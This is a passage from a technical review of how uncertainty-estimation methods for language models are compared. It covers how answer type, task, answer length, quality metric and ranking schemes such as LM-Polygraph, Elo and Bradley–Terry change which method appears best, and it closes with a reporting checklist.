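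| Method | Llama, single | Llama, multi | Gemma, single | Gemma, multi | Qwen, single | Qwen, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.539 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| DegMat | 0.639 | 0.595 | 0.486 | 0.420 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| Semantic density | 0.741 | 0.528 | 0.589 | 0.401 | 0.470 | 0.490 |
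| Stated confidence | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.572 | 0.400 |

Semantic density, which measures how close the samples are in meaning to the judged answer, fits the prediction best. With Llama, it had the highest PRR of all 20 methods on single-answer questions but scored below sequence probability on multi-answer ones. Semantic entropy fits less well, because its performance dropped sharply only for Gemma and improved for Llama.

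A likely reason is that every question in the multi-answer set has several right answers. If this raises the entropy of each question by a similar amount, the ranking hardly changes. The problem should be worse in a set that mixes single-answer and multi-answer questions. The desert question (entropy 2.30), with no wrong answers, would rank as more uncertain than a single-answer question on which the model is split evenly between a right and a wrong answer (entropy 0.69). Ordinary benchmarks can contain an unlabelled mixture of both types.

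### When the question is ambiguous

For ambiguous questions, Goloburda and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models did so at most 3.5 per cent of the time, so nearly every response counted as wrong. The researchers scored these questions together with single-answer questions. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a method gives ambiguous questions higher uncertainty than clear ones.

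No method was best at this across the three models. Stated confidence did best for Qwen, with a PRR of 0.556 against 0.441 for the next best method. For Llama it scored 0.372, while semantic density scored 0.660. Samples can agree closely on an ambiguous question if the model always uses the same interpretation, in which case sampling more answers will not reveal the ambiguity.

The researchers also combined all three versions and report that methods based only on agreement between samples often came first, but this result is not very secure. For Gemma and Qwen, it depends on a single method, the number of meaning groups, which had PRRs of 0.557 and 0.502 respectively. Without it, semantic entropy would lead for Gemma and stated confidence for Qwen. For Llama, the top four methods are within 0.002 of one another.

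The high scores for the number of meaning groups may partly come from ties. The method produces small whole numbers, so many answers share a score, and the rejection curve then depends on the order in which the software removes tied answers. If the combined file keeps the ambiguous questions together, that order could raise or lower the PRR considerably. The paper also reports rank correlations with correctness, which do not depend on the order of tied answers. For Qwen on the combined set, the correlation was 0.326 for the number of groups and 0.366 for sequence probability, even though the number of groups had a PRR 0.108 higher.

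### Different tasks favour different methods

The form of the answer also affects the ranking. Vashurin and colleagues tested two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarisation. The table shows PRRs for answers of different lengths, pooled over the tasks and both models, with AlignScore as the measure of quality.

| Answer length in characters | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
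|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability performs best on the shortest answers, and DegMat performs best on those of seven characters or more. The effects of length and task are hard to separate, because the shortest answers include the option letters of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the longest include summaries. On MMLU, the probability of the chosen letter contains most of the information that repeated sampling could provide, and sampling methods performed much worse. In summarisation, most methods based on token probabilities did about as well as random removal, or worse.

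How well stated confidence worked also depended on the task. With instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, it did better than sampling methods on MMLU but clearly worse on CoQA and TriviaQA. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about asking a model for its confidence, depending on whether they tested only multiple-choice questions, as in MMLU, or only open ones.

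Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo, the chess rating system, to compare methods on different types of task. They treated each combination of model and dataset as a game, won by the method with the higher AUROC. The methods' ratings differed between question answering, code and constrained text. G-NLL did well on code, as did EigenScore, which measures how spread out the samples are in the model's internal representations. P(True) did not stand out on any task.

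Elo ratings can combine results from papers that test different sets of methods, but they ignore how large each win is. The software replays the same games many times until the ratings stabilize. The study lists only five models for code, so a code rating based on 100,000 simulated games still depends on five results per pair of methods.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Ielanskyi and colleagues also rated the methods separately for base models and instruction-tuned ones. All the methods did poorly on base models, where a random score had a high rating because it won many of its head-to-head comparisons. Perplexity was above average on instruction-tuned models, although it was not the best choice for any task.

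Nikitin and colleagues also found that methods using token probabilities did better on base models than on instruction-tuned ones, so they recommend adding those probabilities to KLE for base models. A ranking of methods from one type of model may therefore not apply to the other, even within the same family.

Accuracy could account for part of the difference. Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 54 to 86 per cent on CoQA and from 74 to 94 per cent on SQuAD, but lowered it from 34 to 21 per cent on BigCodeBench. Switching from a base model to its tuned version therefore changes the share of correct answers as well as the token probabilities.

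## Attempts at a common standard

One remedy for incompatible protocols is to run every method under the same protocol. Vashurin and colleagues tried this by extending the LM-Polygraph library into a benchmark of 29 uncertainty methods, some with several variants. The benchmark covers question answering, summarisation, translation and fact-checking.

### What the LM-Polygraph benchmark fixes

All the methods run from one code base on the same questions, with at most 2,000 per dataset, or 100 per subject for MMLU. The prompts are also fixed, with five solved examples for TriviaQA, MMLU and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and none for summarisation or translation. The maximum answer length is the 99th percentile of the reference lengths in the training data. The main tests use two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. The metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), with up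 to half of the answers removed.

The methods also share their sampling settings, but the paper doesn't give N or the temperature, so readers have to look them up in the code repository. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, methods that ask the model to state its confidence use their own prompts, so they may score different answers from the other methods, even within the benchmark.

The table shows mean PRRs for some of the methods, including three not yet described. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) replaces each token with its likely alternatives and measures how much of their probability belongs to alternatives that keep the meaning. SAR combines TokenSAR's weighting of tokens with the similarity between sampled answers. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples.

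| Method | Question answering, Stable LM | Question answering, Mistral | Summaries and translation, Stable LM | Summaries and translation, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| CCP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DegMat | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
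| P(True) | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Semantic entropy does worse than sequence probability on question answering and better on longer texts, with both models. Everything else is the same for the two methods, so this is better evidence of a real difference between tasks than any comparison across papers. SAR is the safest choice in the table because it is at or near the top in every column.

For fact-checking, the models wrote biographies of 100 people, and GPT-4 labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. CCP had an AUROC of 0.74 on Mistral's English biographies, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability and 0.62 for P(True). Semantic entropy and the other sampling methods were not tested because a second biography may not contain the claim being scored. GPT-4's labels matched human labels for 98 per cent of sampled English claims and 89 per cent of those in Arabic, Russian and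 Chinese.

### One correctness function for everyone

A shared benchmark still needs a correctness function. MMLU and GSM8K have answers that a program can check, but for most other tasks Vashurin and colleagues relied on AlignScore. They also scored the translations with COMET, a model built to rate translation quality, and which method is better depends on which of the two measures is used. The table gives PRRs for translation from German.

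| Method | COMET, Stable LM | AlignScore, Stable LM | COMET, Mistral | AlignScore, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| DegMat | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The translations and the uncertainties are identical in each pair of columns, so the quality measure alone reverses the ranking. One possible reason is that AlignScore and this version of DegMat both depend on a model that judges whether one text supports another, so they could share some mistakes.

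The discrepancy is larger for summarisation. With Stable LM, a method called conditional pointwise mutual information had a PRR of 0.61 with ROUGE-L as the quality measure and 0.04 with AlignScore. The model's summaries had an average AlignScore of only 0.03, compared with 0.77 for its answers on CoQA. Nearly every summary scored badly on AlignScore, so the PRR based on it depends on a few exceptions.

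Ielanskyi and colleagues tried tests that need no correctness function. In one, they shuffled some of the words in a passage before asking a question about it, and checked whether uncertainty rose with the share of words moved. Answer length did very well on this test. This result calls for caution, because a method's uncertainty estimate can rise when a passage is damaged without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

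### Turning many results into one ranking

Even with a full table of results, which method comes out ahead can depend on how the results are averaged. With Stable LM, lexical similarity beats sequence probability on three of the four question-answering datasets, so it has the better average rank (6.25 against 8.88, among 28 variants). But sequence probability has the higher mean PRR (0.43 against 0.42) because it leads by 0.52 to 0.34 on the fourth, MMLU.

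Instead of averaging scores or ranks, Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo ratings. If methods A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, meaning its expected share of wins, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, the rating moves towards the result:

new R_A = R_A + k × (result − E_A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and k sets the size of the step. The odds of a win, E_A / (1 − E_A), simplify to 10^((R_A − R_B)/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or 10 wins in 11 comparisons.

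The same formula can combine experiments that only partly overlap. Suppose one paper finds that A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and another finds that B beats C with odds of 2 to 1. The rating gaps of 191 and 120 points add up to 311, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1 that A beats C, although nobody has compared the two.

This works only if B is the same method in both papers. As an earlier section showed, P(True) beat discrete semantic entropy on Mistral's answers with two samples and lost to it with five. If one paper used two samples and the other used ten, "semantic entropy" refers to a different method in each, and it can't be used to compare their results.

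McCabe and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each method a strength s:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Setting s = 10^(R/400) turns this into the Elo formula. Unlike Elo, Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once, so their order does not matter. For each combination of five models and three datasets, McCabe and colleagues compared every pair of methods 100 times, each time drawing AUROCs at random from a range around each method's measured value and recording the winner. They then fitted the strengths and computed a 95 per cent interval for each method's rank.

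| Methods | Rank interval |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' estimate of the number of meanings; KLE | 1–3 |
| McCabe and colleagues' estimate of the number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | 3–4 |
| Corrected discrete semantic entropy | 4–5 |
| SNNE, which uses similarities between samples | 6 |
| Semantic entropy; discrete semantic entropy; the Chao–Shen correction of it; number of meaning groups; Good–Turing estimate of the number of meanings | 7–11 |

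Five of the eleven methods, including semantic entropy, have the same rank interval, 7 to 11, so there is not enough data to order them. A ranking without intervals would have placed one of them seventh and another last.

The other intervals are probably too narrow, because there are 1,500 simulated matches for each pair of methods but only 15 combinations of model and dataset. For an even win rate, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,500 independent matches and about 25 points with 15. Simulating more matches would shrink the intervals without adding information about how the methods would do on a new model. Five methods remained tied even with intervals this narrow, which makes the tie more convincing.

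### What a single rating hides

The LM-Polygraph results include sequence probability and DegMat on two models and four question-answering datasets, and each method wins four of the eight comparisons. These results alone would give the two methods equal ratings, but the winner depends entirely on the dataset. DegMat wins on CoQA and TriviaQA with both models, while sequence probability wins on MMLU and GSM8K with both. Adding another multiple-choice dataset would probably put sequence probability ahead.

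Summaries of results can also conflict within one paper. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalisation hurts almost everywhere except in the shuffled-word test. But in their count of top-three finishes on question answering, the length-normalised form of semantic entropy did far better than the plain form. This could be because the method alternates between very good and very poor results, or because of a labelling error.

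Separate ratings for each task avoid some of this, at the price of fewer results behind each rating.

### Sharing the answers themselves

A third approach is to publish the model's outputs, so that other researchers can compute their own uncertainty estimates from the same samples. Ciosek and colleagues promise that once their paper is accepted, they will release the 1.2 million answers they stored for their experiments, 100 for each prompt. They want to help researchers without graphics processors.

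Storing the model's answers would make estimators of semantic entropy much easier to compare. Two teams could use the same five answers to each question, so a difference in AUROC could not come from differences in the sampled answers. They could also relabel the judged answers with a new correctness function without running the original model again.

Inv-Entropy cannot use the stored samples because it needs answers to paraphrased questions, and stated confidence cannot use them because it needs a different prompt. All the samples were generated at a temperature of 1.0, so researchers cannot use them to test how a ranking changes with temperature. Sharing data can also spread mistakes. Ciosek and colleagues started from code that left out the end-of-answer probability, and if they had not fixed it, the error would have affected everyone who used the stored probabilities.

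The table compares the three approaches. Elo and Bradley–Terry share a column because both take finished scores as input.

| Choice | LM-Polygraph benchmark | Elo or Bradley–Terry rating | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Fixed in the code | Open | Open, up to 100 |
| Temperature | Fixed in the code | Open | Fixed: 1.0 for samples, 0.1 for the judged answer |
| Access | Recorded for each method | Open | Text and sequence probabilities |
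| Correctness function | Fixed for each task | Open | Open, since anyone can relabel |
| Dataset | Fixed | Open, with separate ratings possible | Fixed: four datasets |
| Cost | Recorded as low, medium or high | Open | Open |

A rating can only summarise experiments whose designers have already made these choices, which is why Ielanskyi and colleagues also average over judges.

### A short reporting list

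Papers could also keep their own protocols and describe them fully. The list below has eight items, each based on a case where the missing information would have changed how to interpret a result.

The last column tests the list on Logit Magnitude, a new method from *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026). The method scores each token in the answer based on the size of its largest logits (the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities), then averages the M highest token scores. It can stop before the answer is complete if no new token has entered the top M for a while.

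| What to report | Why it matters | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the model generated the judged answer | Judging a different answer changed the AUROC of the same method on SQuAD | T = 1.0, as for the samples |
| N for each method | P(True) and discrete semantic entropy swapped places between N = 2 and N = 5 | Absent from the list of sampling settings; token counts imply about ten |
| Sampling temperature, and which probabilities the method uses | Inv-Entropy led DegMat at T = 0.3 and trailed it at T = 1.4 | T = 1.0, with only the 20 likeliest tokens allowed |
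| The exact version of each method | A different grouping rule changed semantic entropy's AUROC on function calls by 0.15 | Text and formula disagree; the code is public |
| Correctness function, with its threshold or prompt and a check against human labels | Sequence probability ranked above semantic entropy under ROUGE-L and below it under a judge | ROUGE-L above 0.3 |
| Number of questions, model accuracy and answer length | Random labelling errors lower AUROC more at 90 per cent accuracy than at 50 per cent | Sizes and average lengths given; accuracy is not in the main results |
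| Access needed, tokens, grouping calls and time | Semantic entropy took 5.5 times as long as G-NLL on function calls | Needs logits; average tokens given |
| Margin of error for the difference between methods | A lead of 0.016 on 800 questions may be chance | Given for each score separately |

Zhu and colleagues do fairly well. The number of samples can be worked out from the token counts. On CoQA with Qwen3.5-4B, semantic entropy used 195.9 tokens per question and the single-answer methods used 19.4, which implies about ten samples. A bigger problem is that the text describes the token score as an L2 norm, the square root of a sum of squares, while the printed formula amounts to adding up the positive logits.

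The correctness function is the most important entry. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and Logit Magnitude probably gives long answers higher uncertainty, because a longer answer has more chances to contain high-scoring tokens. If token scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of the top five would be 0.50 for a five-token answer and 0.86 for a twenty-token one. The same combination of length biases favoured sequence probability in the original *LM-Polygraph* study.

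The published scores fit this explanation. With Qwen3.5-4B, Logit Magnitude scored 0.770 and semantic entropy 0.667 on questions about medical records, where answers averaged 43 tokens. On news questions, where answers averaged 16 tokens, Logit Magnitude scored 0.751 and semantic entropy 0.761. These scores don't prove the explanation, because the medical and news questions differ in more than answer length. Relabelling the answers with an LLM judge and adding answer length as a baseline would show how much of Logit Magnitude's lead on the medical questions is real.

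The reporting list cannot remove such a bias, but it gives readers enough information to suspect one. Filling it in also takes little work, since researchers already know almost everything on it by the time they write the paper.

### The case against one fixed protocol

One objection to requiring every paper to use the same settings, rather than only to report them, is that researchers would then develop methods that suit those settings. Under a ROUGE-L standard, the probe that Santilli and colleagues trained on word-overlap labels would have looked like a success. A standard based on AlignScore could reward methods that share AlignScore's mistakes, and nobody would notice while every paper used it.

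A standard can also go out of date. Asking a model about its own confidence mostly worked poorly in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, and Vashurin and colleagues suggested that one such method, P(True), failed because the models tested were too small. In the 2026 evaluation by Wang and Zhang, which used newer models and different prompts, two methods that ask for confidence performed best. If the field had standardized on the older models, researchers might have stopped working on these methods.

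Uncertainty estimates also have several uses, and a single evaluation protocol may not suit any of them. Liang and colleagues describe systems that decline to answer, revise an answer that the supplied text does not support, ask the user to clarify a question, or review their own reasoning. Most evaluations test only whether the answer is correct. Correctness is a reasonable target when a system must decide whether to answer, but a model can also give a correct answer that its source does not support, or a confident answer to an ambiguous question.

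Even when uncertainty estimates are used only to decide when to decline to answer, the ranking of methods can depend on how many answers a system may reject. LM-Polygraph's PRR allows a system to reject up to half, which would be impractical for most services. In the function-calling study, lowering that limit to 30 per cent put semantic entropy ahead of plain G-NLL.

These objections are much weaker if researchers use a shared protocol alongside their own. A paper on medical questions could report one result under the LM-Polygraph settings, so readers can compare it with earlier work, and another with the model, rejection limit and correctness checks that a hospital would use. If the two results disagree, researchers can change one setting at a time to find out why.
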